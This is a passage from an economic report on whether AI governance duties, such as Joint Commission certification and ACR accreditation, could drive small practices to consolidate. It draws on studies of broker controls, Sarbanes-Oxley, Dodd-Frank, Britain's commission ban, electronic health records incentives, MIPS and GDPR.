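Applicants for the Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification need a register of their AI products, a record of changes to them, continuing monitoring and training for each role. Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should sit on the governance body, but decided against it because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. Leaving the membership open lowers the fixed cost, since a few people can fill every role. Still, the first organization to earn the certificate, in August, was the New Jersey system Hackensack Meridian Health, which had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes (2026), *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). One early certification is weak evidence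 of who will eventually qualify, but a hospital that starts with no governance would have had more to do.

Voluntary programs can become compulsory if payment depends on them. The American College of Radiology has launched an AI accreditation program that will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Medicare already pays doctors' offices for MRI and CT scans only if they are accredited for that imaging, and the College is one of the approved accreditors. If Medicare ever extended the requirement to AI, small imaging practices would have to pay for AI governance or give up the tools or the Medicare income.

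### Are small practices paying or skipping?

Doctors have adopted AI faster than their practices have adopted rules for it. The AMA found that 81 percent of physicians use AI. In a January 2026 poll of medical group leaders that Harrop reports, 56 percent had no AI governance or policy, 22 percent were developing one, 20 percent had one in place, and 2 percent were unsure.

The two surveys measure different things, since a doctor who looks up a drug interaction with a chatbot counts as a user even if the practice has bought no AI. Large groups employ many doctors, so a few groups with policies could cover a large share of physicians. Harrop gives a closer comparison, with 71 percent of practice leaders reporting some use of AI for patient visits by mid-2025. If the two groups of leaders are comparable and few practices have stopped using AI since, at least 27 percent of practices use AI for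 visits but neither have a policy nor are developing one.

Some groups without a policy told the pollsters that they did not use AI yet. Others used it to draft clinical notes, request insurers' approval for treatment, take meeting notes or answer general questions. Most of these uses carry less risk than a tool that predicts sepsis, so it may be sensible to skip a formal audit. Having no policy is harder to defend, because staff may paste patient information into a public chatbot without knowing that they should not.

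Small practices probably skip more, though the poll does not compare them with large groups. Some respondents said a committee or corporate office handled AI oversight, an option only larger organizations have. The very smallest practices may also be underrepresented, since many have no manager to answer such a poll. Governance does seem to be spreading, as 73 percent of the organizations in a late 2024 survey had no formal structure for it.

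Small practices therefore seem to be mostly avoiding compliance costs, and many independent hospitals do without predictive AI. Neither response gives owners much reason to sell now. That could change if insurers or Medicare began to ask for proof of AI governance, because a practice that had avoided the work for years would have to do it all at once.

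## What earlier rules did to brokers, banks and auditors

In 2014 the SEC made a group of American brokers document their internal controls and have auditors review them, so they had to catch up on compliance work all at once. This is the closest precedent for AI duties because most of the work was building systems and keeping records. The rule did not cover thousands of other brokers, who can serve as a comparison group. Economists have also studied small audit firms after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and community banks after the Dodd-Frank Act, and British officials have reviewed the effects on financial advisers of a ban on commission. These cases offer weaker comparisons, but the firms responded in quite different ways, which helps show when a compliance cost drives firms out of the market.

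### What the broker rule required

Carrying brokers hold their customers' cash and securities, while other brokers must promptly pass on any customer assets they receive. About 5 percent of US brokers are carrying brokers, and they range from Charles Schwab to firms with a handful of employees. Most customers probably don't know the difference, since both kinds of broker charge in similar ways and rarely mention it.

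The SEC tightened its reporting rule for brokers after several large Ponzi schemes were exposed and the carrying broker MF Global failed. For financial years ending on or after June 1, 2014, managers of carrying brokers had to state that their controls would prevent, or promptly detect, any failure to hold enough safe assets or to keep customers' assets apart from the firm's own. In effect, a carrying broker needed records showing that it had complied at every moment. Many relied on years-old in-house software and could not easily explain to auditors how it produced its reports. A firm that adopts AI tools now and writes its policy later may have the same difficulty.

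Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues (2024), in *RegTech*, followed carrying and other brokers from 2010 to 2017, using a difference-in-differences model of the form

y = firm effect + district-year effect + β × (carrying × after) + controls + error.

Here y is an outcome such as the number of servers a broker uses. The firm effect removes lasting differences between brokers, and the district-year effect removes changes shared by all brokers in a district in a given year. β is the extra change at carrying brokers from 2014 on, relative to other brokers. Carrying brokers averaged 1,468 employees and the others 139, so the economists controlled for size and also compared carrying brokers with closely matched firms. Before the rule, the two groups adopted new software at similar rates.

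### Higher budgets and lower profits

Almost 60 percent of carrying brokers had no enterprise resource planning software, which joins a firm's accounts, records and staff data in one system. The rule raised the share of these brokers adopting it each year by 16 percentage points. Carrying brokers also ended up with about 19 percent more servers and a larger share of compliance staff with technical skills. The share of traditional compliance jobs did not clearly change, which suggests firms met the rule mainly by buying systems.

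IT budgets at carrying brokers rose 24 percent relative to other brokers. Yearly net income, as a share of the firm's average capital before the rule, fell by about 14 percentage points, so a broker with $1 million of capital would have earned about $137,000 a year less. The losses varied widely with firm size and existing technology.

| Carrying brokers | Change in IT budget | Change in profit, as a share of pre-rule capital |
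|---|---|---|
| All | +24% | −13.7 points |
| Largest tenth by headcount | +4% (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| The rest | +29% | −20.8 points |
| Stronger technology before the rule | not reported | −13.4 points |
| Weaker technology before the rule | not reported | −28.9 points |

The rule had little effect on the largest firms, while a smaller firm with the sample's median IT budget, about $450,000, would have spent about $130,000 more a year. A fixed cost would produce this pattern.

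The profit figures are less certain than the budget figures. For the smaller firms, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 points to a rise of about 2. Charoenwong and colleagues describe the overall fall as about a third of average profits before the rule, but that average covers all brokers, most of whom were exempt. Carrying brokers averaged a small loss over the eight years, so their profits probably fell by more than they had been earning. Accounting rules also let firms spread the cost of hardware and software over several years, which delays part of the effect on profits.

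### Fewer complaints, at a high price

The new systems had uses beyond complying with the rule. Suppose a broker can buy record-keeping software for $100,000 and a program that tracks staff contact with customers for $20,000. The tracking program is worth $50,000 to the broker but works only with the record-keeping software. Without the rule, the broker buys neither, because the two together cost $120,000 for a benefit of $50,000. Once the rule forces the broker to buy the record-keeping software, that money is a sunk cost, meaning the broker cannot recover it, and adding the tracking program gains the broker $30,000. The broker's net loss from the rule is then $70,000 instead of $100,000.

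Carrying brokers behaved much like this. Each year after the rule, they were 11 percentage points more likely than other brokers to add new customer-tracking technology to their websites and 3 points more likely to have software for managing communications. They did not buy more payroll or recruitment software, which has little to do with monitoring customers' accounts, so the increase was probably not part of a general rise in spending.

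The chance that a carrying broker received at least one customer complaint in a year fell by 4.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 12.8 percent. The chance of a customer-initiated misconduct case fell by 3.6 points. Customers commonly complain about unsuitable recommendations, unauthorized trades and commissions, none of which the rule addressed.

Carrying brokers do not seem to have behaved better after 2014 simply because closer attention from regulators frightened them. The number of complaints filed by regulators did not change, and the pattern was no different for brokers near a regulator's office than for those farther away. Complaints that mentioned fraud, forgery or theft, which were the most likely to interest an auditor, also stayed level while the others fell. Charoenwong and colleagues could not rule out some effect from closer attention, which is hard to measure.

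For the smaller brokers, IT spending rose by more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints. That comparison omits the value of a better reputation. It also omits the purpose of the rule, since the study did not examine whether customers' assets became safer, as Kowaleski pointed out to Collier. Any verdict on AI duties that counted only firms' costs and savings would have the same gap. A medical group that logs AI outputs for an examiner might also learn which notes its doctors correct most often, but the brokers' experience suggests that such side benefits would pay for only a small part of the work.

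### Who bought whom

Charoenwong and colleagues inferred mergers from registration records, counting a purchase when a broker or investment adviser disappeared and at least 90 percent of its staff joined the same broker the next year. The yearly chance of buying another firm roughly doubled in 2014 among larger carrying brokers that already had good technology. It fell slightly among larger ones with poor technology and did not rise among small ones.

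"Larger" here means above the median headcount, and the median broker in the full sample had only 11 employees. The purchases also included brokers and advisers that the rule did not cover, so the sellers had not necessarily struggled to comply with it. The evidence is clearer about the buyers, which had little to fix and could put more people on systems they already owned.

Staff also moved toward carrying brokers without any merger. After the rule, an adviser's likelihood of leaving a non-carrying broker for a carrying one rose by an amount equal to 23 percent of the usual rate of moves between any two firms. Most of the shift came in 2014 and 2015, after which it leveled off. This fits poorly with a simple account in which a rule drives professionals away from the firms it burdens. Advisers may have been drawn to the better technology that carrying brokers now had.

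The economists measured concentration by calculating each county's HHI from the number of people each carrying broker employed there. In counties where carrying brokers had an above-median share of jobs, the index rose by about 290 points more than in other counties, from an average of roughly 3,500. It did not rise among non-carrying brokers. The number of carrying brokers in the high-share counties fell by about 7 percent relative to the others, or roughly half a firm in the average county. A broker could drop out of a county's count by closing its branch there, even if it stayed in business elsewhere.

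An antitrust agency would worry about an increase of 290 points, but this index is a poor guide to how much choice customers have. It leaves out about 95 percent of brokers, who compete for many of the same customers. It also measures headcount, and a firm that automates its back office may serve more customers with fewer people. Charoenwong and colleagues did not study whether customers paid more or received worse service overall, so the net effect on welfare is unknown.

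The study is still the best evidence that documentation duties can cause consolidation. It has a known date, a comparison group and consistent results, with small firms losing the most, better-equipped firms buying others and the number of covered firms falling. Its main weakness as a precedent is that carrying brokers were an unusual and mostly large minority. The median independent law firm or medical practice resembles them much less than a mid-sized bank does.

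### Small audit firms after Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects the firms that audit companies reporting to the SEC. Until then, accountants had mostly reviewed one another's work through their professional body. Auditors warned Congress and the SEC that many local and regional firms would stop auditing these companies, according to *Local and regional audit firms and the market for SEC audits* (Read, Rama and Raghunandan, 2004).

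*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that over 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the public-company audit market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A firm with one such client had to recover the whole cost of registering, preparing for inspections and updating its procedures from that client. It could instead give up the client and stay open, doing tax work and auditing private companies.

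DeFond and Lennox concluded that the firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed. Departing firms were more likely to have avoided peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and they received harsher reports when they were reviewed or inspected. The new auditors of their former clients were also more likely to warn that a company might not survive the coming year, which DeFond and Lennox took as a sign of stricter auditing. If they are right, the inspections improved audits partly by driving out weak auditors.

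Fargher, Jiang and Yu tested the same claim with different measures in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors* and did not confirm it. The departing auditors were no worse than the small firms that took over their clients, judged by how often clients later had to correct their financial statements and by discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates.

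The disagreement is partly about what counts as quality. A firm that intends to leave has little reason to prepare for a review or follow a new regulator's rules, so some of the failures that DeFond and Lennox counted may reflect a decision to leave rather than poor auditing. But this does not explain the harsher reports. Corrected financial statements are closer to what investors care about, but they are uncommon, especially among a small auditor's few clients, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The number of departures is much better established than the claim that the weaker firms were the ones that left. It is also unclear how many of the 600 would have left anyway, because there is no comparison group of auditors that the Act did not cover.

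For AI rules, it matters whether the firms driven out are careless or merely small. Clients lose little if the professionals who leave are mainly those who never checked their tools, but they lose choice and gain nothing in accuracy if those who leave are careful practitioners with too few clients to pay for the paperwork.

### Community banks: how fixed is the cost?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote American banking rules after the financial crisis. Congress aimed it mainly at large banks and exempted small ones from several provisions, including the cap on debit card fees and direct supervision by the new consumer protection bureau. Small banks still complained about its cost. The Philadelphia Fed (2016) concluded that the bureau's mortgage rules probably affected small banks significantly, despite the exemptions, but that the cap on card fees did not appear to hurt them.

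In the St. Louis Fed study, the smallest banks, with under $100 million in assets, spent an average of $163,800 on compliance in 2014. The largest, with $1 billion to $10 billion, spent $1.8 million. The larger banks' compliance spending was 11 times as high, but their total non-interest expenses were about 33 times as high, so compliance took up three times as large a share of expenses at the smallest banks. As a rough estimate, these figures imply that compliance spending rises by about 60 percent when a bank doubles its expenses, compared with zero for a completely fixed cost and 100 percent for a fully variable one.

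That advantage is weaker than the one in the cost formula for AI governance, because larger banks also face more rules and do more work. The larger banks in the sample did not seem to be saving money by complying badly, since supervisors' confidential ratings of their management were, if anything, better than those of smaller banks.

The gap in compliance costs between smaller and larger banks has persisted. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025) uses ten yearly surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, where Siems is chief economist. It compares the smallest quarter of responding banks, those with assets below $121 million in 2015 and $188 million in 2024, with the largest quarter. The smallest attributed 11 to 15.5 percent of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year, and the largest 5.6 to 9.6 percent. The difference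 was statistically significant every year.

The gap between small and large banks was widest in consulting. Siems and Ross report in *Too Small to Scale* that small banks attributed roughly 50 to 64 percent of their consulting costs to compliance, while the largest banks attributed 19 to 30 percent. This supports the suspicion that Trebbi and colleagues, who counted only wages, missed much of what small firms spend on compliance. Legal costs were the exception, with no consistent difference between small and large banks, possibly because a lawyer's bill depends more on the dispute than on the size of the bank.

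Bankers made these estimates themselves, and only about one bank in ten took part each year. Bankers who resent regulation may have been more likely to respond. Siems and Ross acknowledge that one banker may call a task compliance while another calls it operations, and that the correlation they found doesn't prove that the costs weaken small banks.

### Did Dodd-Frank make small banks merge?

The most quoted evidence that Dodd-Frank pushed banks toward consolidation is a 2013 survey of about 200 banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann (2014) ran it for the Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors lighter regulation, and reported the results in *How Are Small Banks Faring Under Dodd-Frank?* The median bank had gone from one compliance employee to two since 2010, and more than 80 percent of banks said their compliance costs had risen by over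 5 percent. Twenty-six percent were considering a merger.

Some of the 26 percent may have hoped to buy another bank, and others may have been considering a sale since before the Act. The survey did not track which banks later merged. Because of the Act, 6 percent of respondents had already stopped offering residential mortgages, and another 10 percent expected to. Dropping one heavily regulated product is less drastic than selling the bank, and resembles the choice of the auditors who gave up their public clients, but the bank still loses a major line of business.

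Later evidence is mixed. Banking Exchange reported that 85 percent of bankers in a survey by state supervisors considered regulatory costs important when weighing an offer for their bank. But these costs can matter in a negotiation without having prompted it. In the latest survey, 12.4 percent of community bankers had seriously considered an offer in the previous year, up from 6 percent in 2024. Yet regulation had become less of a concern, according to the headline of American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*.

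Studies of bank finances find that the rules were costly, but not that they caused a wave of sales. Siems describes research by Ken Cyree, who followed bank holding companies with under $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014. After Dodd-Frank, their returns fell, they hired more staff and they made fewer loans per employee. Return on assets fell by an estimated 0.08 percentage points or so, which is about $80,000 a year for a bank with $100 million in assets. This was roughly a tenth of a typical small bank's profit, perhaps enough to lead a few owners to sell. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business* links the Act's fixed costs to a decline in small business loans, which was twice as large at small banks.

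Small banks had been disappearing for decades before Dodd-Frank, which makes it hard to attribute their decline to the Act. Stanley (2016) told a House committee that the number of community banks had fallen every year since 1984. Peirce and colleagues cite FDIC counts averaging 346 mergers a year from 1985 to 2000 and 182 a year from 2000 to 2011. By their own count, the number of banks with up to $10 billion in assets fell from 11,058 in 1993 to 6,279 in 2013, or about 2.8 percent a year. In Siems's tables, the total number of commercial banks fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, or about 3.4 percent a year. The two counts use different definitions of a bank, but together they suggest that the decline continued after Dodd-Frank at a similar or slightly faster pace. If the Act had been forcing many owners to sell, the change should have been more abrupt.

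### The banks that never opened

Closures and mergers explain only part of the decline. Until the crisis, new banks had replaced many of those that vanished. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that more than 130 new banks opened per year on average between 1976 and 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. Regulation can consolidate a profession in this way without forcing anybody out, and closure counts miss the people who never open a firm.

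Adams and Gramlich, both economists at the Federal Reserve, modeled how local income, population, unemployment, interest rates and the regulatory period affected whether a bank opened in a given county and year. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline in new banks after the crisis would have happened without any change in regulation, mainly because of the weak economy and low interest rates. New banks earn less when rates are low because they have no older loans at higher rates. Existing banks also nearly stopped opening branches in new areas at the same time, so rules that applied only to new banks could not fully explain the decline.

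Very few new banks opened even after the Federal Reserve's main rate reached 5.25 to 5.5 percent in 2023, which suggests that low rates had not been the main obstacle. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, counted fewer than seven new banks a year on average between 2010 and 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006. They concluded that technology was the main cause of the decline, since large banks can now reach customers anywhere online and spread the cost of their software over millions of accounts. Regulation also reduced the number of new banks, but by less.

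Their model has one observation per year for 64 years, and it measures technology by national spending on computers and software. That spending has risen almost continuously, so the estimated effect of technology could include the effect of anything else that rose steadily over the same period. The measure of regulation is no better, because one of its variables is the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers every industry. Neither study isolates the effect of regulation well, but both find that it is a secondary cause. Bank formation has not recovered, so the effect may be somewhat larger than Adams and Gramlich allowed.

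With AI, the effects of the technology are hard to separate from the effects of the rules. If large firms benefit more from AI, small firms may decline even if compliance costs them nothing. Researchers who compared the number of independent practices before and after AI rules arrived could easily attribute the effect of the tools to the rules.

### Britain's ban on commission

From December 31, 2012, British financial advisers could no longer accept commission from companies whose investments they recommended to retail customers. They had to agree on a fee with each client instead. The same reform, the Retail Distribution Review, required them to hold a qualification roughly equal to the first year of a university degree. Britain's regulator counted about 40,000 retail investment advisers at the end of 2011 and about 31,000 a year later, when the ban began.

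Little of this burden was a fixed cost for the firm, because a company with 100 advisers needed 100 qualified people, while a solo adviser needed one. The burden was fixed for each adviser, however, so it was heaviest for those close to retirement, who had few years left to benefit from the studying. Advisers whose clients would not pay a visible fee also lost income, whatever the size of their firm.

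Some of the largest companies left too. Barclays closed its advice service for ordinary branch customers in 2011, and Lloyds stopped advising customers with less than £100,000 to invest. The banks could do this without much harm because, unlike independent advisers, they had other business to fall back on.

Official reviews disagreed somewhat about the damage. A 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority found little evidence that advice had become much harder to get, and most of the remaining advisers could still take on clients. A 2016 joint review with the Treasury concluded that good advice was mainly available to wealthier people. Adviser numbers then recovered to around 36,000 by the end of the decade, and most adviser firms still had five or fewer advisers, so the reform did not turn the industry into one of large firms. Because Britain had no comparison group of advisers outside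 the ban, the official counts cannot separate the ban's effects from those of the weak economy or of advisers retiring on schedule.

### What AI duties have in common with these rules

| Rule | How fixed the cost was for a firm | How a firm could avoid it | How fast firms or professionals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker controls, 2014 | Mostly fixed | Stop holding customers' assets, which almost none did | Purchases rose within a year |
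| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Largely fixed | Drop public companies and keep other clients | Over 600 auditors, mostly within two years |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Partly fixed | Drop mortgages or another product | Slowly, along an older trend |
| British commission ban, 2012 | Mostly per adviser | Stop advising retail customers | Nearly a quarter of advisers in a year, then a partial recovery |

The size of the fixed cost does not explain how quickly firms and advisers left. British advisers left fastest, under a rule that imposed little fixed cost on the firm, while community banks faced a substantial fixed cost and declined at about the same pace as before. A firm deadline and an easy way to leave seem to have mattered more. An auditor could drop two public clients by letter, and an adviser near retirement could stop a year or two early, but a bank's owners had to find a buyer and get regulators'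 approval.

Like the broker rule, AI duties require fixed paperwork, including an inventory, written controls and evidence that somebody tested them. Firms can also avoid these duties by doing other work, as auditors could under Sarbanes-Oxley. A lawyer who finds the vetting too expensive can go back to drafting without AI, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up public-company clients was for an auditor. On this evidence, small firms would give up the AI tool first, and a count of closures would miss that response.

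AI duties in the United States do not include a general obligation that takes effect at a known time, the one feature all four earlier rules shared. Supervisors and clients are adding demands gradually, which gives small firms time to adapt and makes a sudden wave of firm sales unlikely. The EU's duties for credit scoring, which start in December 2027, are closer to the broker rule, though a small lender could avoid them by scoring applicants without AI.

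The broker rule forced firms to replace their record-keeping systems, and most could not practically avoid it, yet the number of carrying brokers in the more exposed counties fell by only about 7 percent relative to other counties. A written AI policy and a yearly review of three tools would cost much less than a new record-keeping system. AI compliance should therefore reduce the number of independent firms by less, unless AI becomes as hard to give up as custody was for a carrying broker.

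## What earlier rules did in health care and data protection

Congress paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records before it penalized those that did not, a gentler approach than it took to brokers' controls or banks' mortgages. Europe's 2018 data protection law offered no payments and covered almost every kind of business. Both are useful precedents for AI rules because much of the compliance work was choosing software, checking suppliers and keeping records.

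### Paying for electronic records

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act was part of the 2009 economic stimulus. From 2011, a doctor who made "meaningful use" of electronic records could earn up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years, or up to $63,750 from Medicaid over six. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors who did not qualify, by 1 percent in the first year and more after that.

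The government raised the standard in stages. Stage 1 covered basics such as recording prescriptions, allergies and diagnoses electronically. Stage 2, from 2014, asked doctors to exchange records with other providers and give patients online access. Stage 3 was meant to go further, but in 2015 Congress voted to merge the doctors' part of the program into a broader quality program. Hospitals stayed in the original program, which has been called Promoting Interoperability since 2018.

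Small practices were still at a disadvantage despite the payments. A practice had to choose the software, pay for its installation and see fewer patients while everyone learned to use it, and the government paid only afterwards. A hospital could give the doctors it employed access to a system it already had. This difference helps explain why people concluded that the program drove practices into hospital ownership.

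### Claims and tests

In the introduction to *Trends in Hospital Ownership of Physician Practices*, Bishop and colleagues (2016) repeated that conclusion, listing the record incentives and new forms of payment among the policies "thought to be large drivers" of hospital ownership. The works they cited there were mostly reports of the trend. One, a Medical Group Management Association survey, found that the share of doctors employed by hospitals rose from 20 percent in 2002 to over 50 percent in 2008, before the HITECH Act existed.

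The study's own data did not support the claim. The study followed 841 medical practices, all owned by doctors at the start, through three telephone surveys between 2006 and 2013, and used an index to score what each practice's record software could do. Among practices with fewer than 20 doctors, scores rose 17.2 points both in those that hospitals bought and in those that stayed independent. Among larger practices, scores rose 29.7 points in those that hospitals bought and 32.2 points in those that stayed independent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

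The small practices that hospitals bought had also started with better technology, scoring 39.6 against 31.4 for the rest. If the cost of electronic records had forced practices to sell, most sellers should have been practices that still had to buy the systems. But some owners may have sold because they had just spent heavily on software, or hospitals may have preferred practices whose records they could connect easily.

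The surveys could have missed some of the effect. The last one ended in 2013, two years before the Medicare penalties began. Practices that had closed could not answer it, and the researchers counted practices sold to larger medical groups as still owned by doctors. The surveys are therefore better evidence against a rush into hospital ownership during the payment years than against consolidation in general.

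### Did the software lead to the mergers?

*Essays on the Economics of Health Care, Productivity, and Market Structure* (Lite 2021), a Harvard dissertation, studied hospitals, not practices. It quotes the chief executive of Wetzel County Hospital, who called a larger system's record software "the most important piece of the puzzle" in a planned merger. The quote shows that software can matter to a seller, but one executive's explanation is little evidence of how often it decides a sale.

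Lite scored more than 5,000 hospitals a year from 2008 to 2015 on a scale from 0, for a hospital without the basic systems, to 7, for a complete electronic record. The average rose from 2.9 to 5.9, or about 0.43 points a year. In the year after a hospital was bought, its score rose by about 0.14 points more than other hospitals' scores did, roughly a third of the usual yearly gain.

The size of the gain depended on the buyer. In estimates that compare each hospital with itself over time, a purchase by a well-equipped system added about 0.2 points to the hospital's yearly gain, while a purchase by a poorly equipped system reduced it by about 0.5 points. Only 28 percent of the purchases were by well-equipped systems buying poorly equipped hospitals. In 65 percent, both the system and the hospital were poorly equipped.

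These results show that mergers affected technology. The argument about compliance costs depends on the reverse, that poor technology led to sales, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Each extra point on the scale lowered a hospital's chance of being bought the next year by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, compared with a usual chance of 2 to 4 percent. Lite calls low capability a significant predictor of being bought in the dissertation's introduction, but the relationship was not statistically significant in the main results and almost disappeared in comparisons of hospitals in the same state and year.

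Even a strong relationship would have been hard to interpret. A hospital that is short of money may put off buying software and also look for a buyer. A hospital that expects to be sold may delay buying software because the new owner will replace it anyway. In both cases the hospital would have poor technology before the sale, but the cost of software would not have caused the sale.

Hospitals with high scores were more likely to belong to a system that was buying hospitals, but a hospital's chance of belonging to one did not rise noticeably as its own score improved. Large, wealthy systems may have been more likely both to buy hospitals and to own good software.

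Researchers who study AI tools in a few years will have the same problem. If practices that joined hospital groups have better AI governance, the groups may have supplied it after the purchase. They would need to know what governance each practice had, and what it had been asked to do, well before its owners started looking for a buyer.

### What it costs to report quality to Medicare

According to *Payment Reform*, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) combined the doctors' record incentives with two older Medicare programs on quality and cost, and added a category for improving clinical practice. Doctors report data each year, Medicare gives them a score, and two years later it raises or lowers their payments. Doctors who treat few Medicare patients are exempt.

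Khullar, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Time and Financial Costs for Physician Practices*, interviewed the leaders of 30 practices about what they spent on MIPS in 2019. The practices spent an average of $12,811 and 201.7 hours per physician. Nurses and medical assistants accounted for 99 of those hours and physicians for 54, but physicians' time is expensive and made up more than half of the cost. Software and consultants accounted for only part of the rest.

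| Type of practice | Average number of physicians | Average cost per physician |
|---|---|---|
| Small primary care | 4.1 | $18,466 |
| Small general surgery | 5.8 | $16,017 |
| Medium primary care | 12.0 | $13,631 |
| Medium general surgery | 19.0 | $9,690 |
| Large multispecialty | 107.0 | $4,107 |

The cost per physician falls steadily as practices get larger. A large practice had about 26 times as many physicians as a small primary care practice but spent roughly six times as much in total. This implies that doubling the number of physicians raises the total cost by about 45 percent, not far from the 60 percent implied by the figures for community banks.

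The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact numbers. Only 30 of the 185 practices that Khullar and colleagues invited took part, and costs varied widely even among similar practices. The only statistically significant cost difference was between small surgical practices and large multispecialty ones. Six of the nine small primary care practices belonged to alternative payment models, in which Medicare ties payment more closely to results, compared with two of the seven large practices. Practices in these models reported higher costs, so size may explain only part of the cost gap.

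For 2018, a perfect score raised a doctor's Medicare payments by only 1.68 percent. At that rate, a doctor would have needed to bill Medicare about $760,000 a year to recover the average cost. Reporting also protected doctors from a penalty of up to 5 percent, and counting that lowers the figure to about $190,000. Clinicians who took part continuously for five years earned only $300 to $4,000 in total, according to *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*.

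Small practices did get some help. GAO's *Medicare* (2021), a report by the agency that audits federal programs, says that over 90 percent of providers earned a small payment increase between 2017 and 2019. Some people GAO interviewed said that parts of the program's design had helped smaller practices participate. Medicare also offered small practices free technical assistance, which may have kept them from being penalized, but their nurses and doctors still had to spend hours entering data.

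The cost of Medicare's reporting program is a useful upper limit for the cost of AI compliance. A small primary care practice spent eight times as much per physician on the program as a five-doctor group would spend to repeat Stanford's audit of one AI tool. Practices were interviewed only once, so the interviews can't show how many later sold. But practices were still taking part at that cost, which suggests that a much smaller bill for AI governance would rarely make owners sell.

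### Europe's data protection law and the vendors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how organizations collect, store and share personal data, and applies to firms anywhere that target people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue. The law matters here mainly because it made businesses responsible for the suppliers they shared data with, much as AI duties make a practice or bank responsible for checking its vendors.

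In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. They combined the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, for a total of more than 27,000 after removing duplicates. Using software that appeared to be a French user, they visited each site 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors the site contacted.

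One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, so the HHI for the whole vendor market rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. That is still very low, but the figure combines advertising, video hosting and every other category into one market. Among audience-measurement vendors, the HHI was already 4,116 and rose by 239 points.

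Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, and without them the index would have fallen by 6 percent. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. The two companies did not gain customers. The share of sites that used Google Analytics fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent, but smaller vendors lost a larger proportion of theirs.

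An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 websites all use one large vendor, and each also uses one of ten small vendors, which have ten customers each. The large vendor has half of the 200 contracts, and the HHI is

50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750.

If half of the sites drop their small vendor, and each small vendor loses five customers, the large vendor has two-thirds of the remaining 150 contracts. The index rises to about 4,556, even though the large vendor has signed no new contracts.

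By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors per website and the overall HHI had returned to about their levels before the law. In advertising, however, sites still had 6.3 percent fewer vendors and the HHI was 6.3 percent higher than before the law. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week figures more than the later ones because the law also affected many sites outside Europe, which left them without a good comparison group. Vendor use had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the law, so the return to the old level may hide a lasting loss relative to that trend.

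### Why buyers kept the largest vendors

The law applied to large and small vendors alike, and much of the concentration came from websites' choices about which vendors to keep. The HHI rose by 25 points both among sites that had installed tools for requesting consent and among sites that had not. The increase therefore did not depend on the mechanism economists had expected, in which consumers agree more readily to share data with companies they recognize.

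Websites may have favored large vendors because they thought them legally safer or because they valued their products more. Johnson and colleagues mention both reasons but do not separate them. Some evidence suggests that legal risk mattered. Concentration rose by 19 percent among vendors likely to handle personal data and by only 6 percent among the others. Sites with a small share of European visitors, which earned little from Europe but still risked a fine on their worldwide revenue, also cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors.

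Most sites kept Google and Facebook, probably because their services were hard to replace. Legal risk does not explain the choice, because keeping them meant extra compliance work in 2018, when neither company had joined the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent. If each vendor adds about the same legal risk, a website that wants to reduce its risk will drop the vendors it values least, and those will tend to be small.

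### What the law cost firms that use data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, measured the effect on a wider range of businesses. They used seven years of customer records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing than the American ones.

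The economists estimated from these changes that the law had raised the cost of using data by 22 percent on average. The increase was 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest. This puts small firms at a clear disadvantage, but data is only a small part of most firms' costs. Total production costs rose by about 0.1 percent in manufacturing, 0.2 percent in services and 0.6 percent in software. A service firm that spends €1 million a year would pay about €1,600 more.

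That estimate covers only variable costs. It leaves out much of what a small firm would notice most, such as the time spent writing its first data policy or the fee for a lawyer to explain the law. The burden on the smallest firms was therefore larger than the estimate, though by how much is unclear.

Profits are a broader measure because they reflect both fixed and variable costs. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 companies outside the EU, comparing those in industries that sold more to European consumers with those in industries that sold less. Profits fell by about 2.1 percent at the more exposed technology firms, while their sales did not change. One-off expenses and wage bills rose, which suggests that compliance work rather than lost customers reduced profits. The effect was not significant across all industries combined, and it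 had faded among technology firms by 2019.

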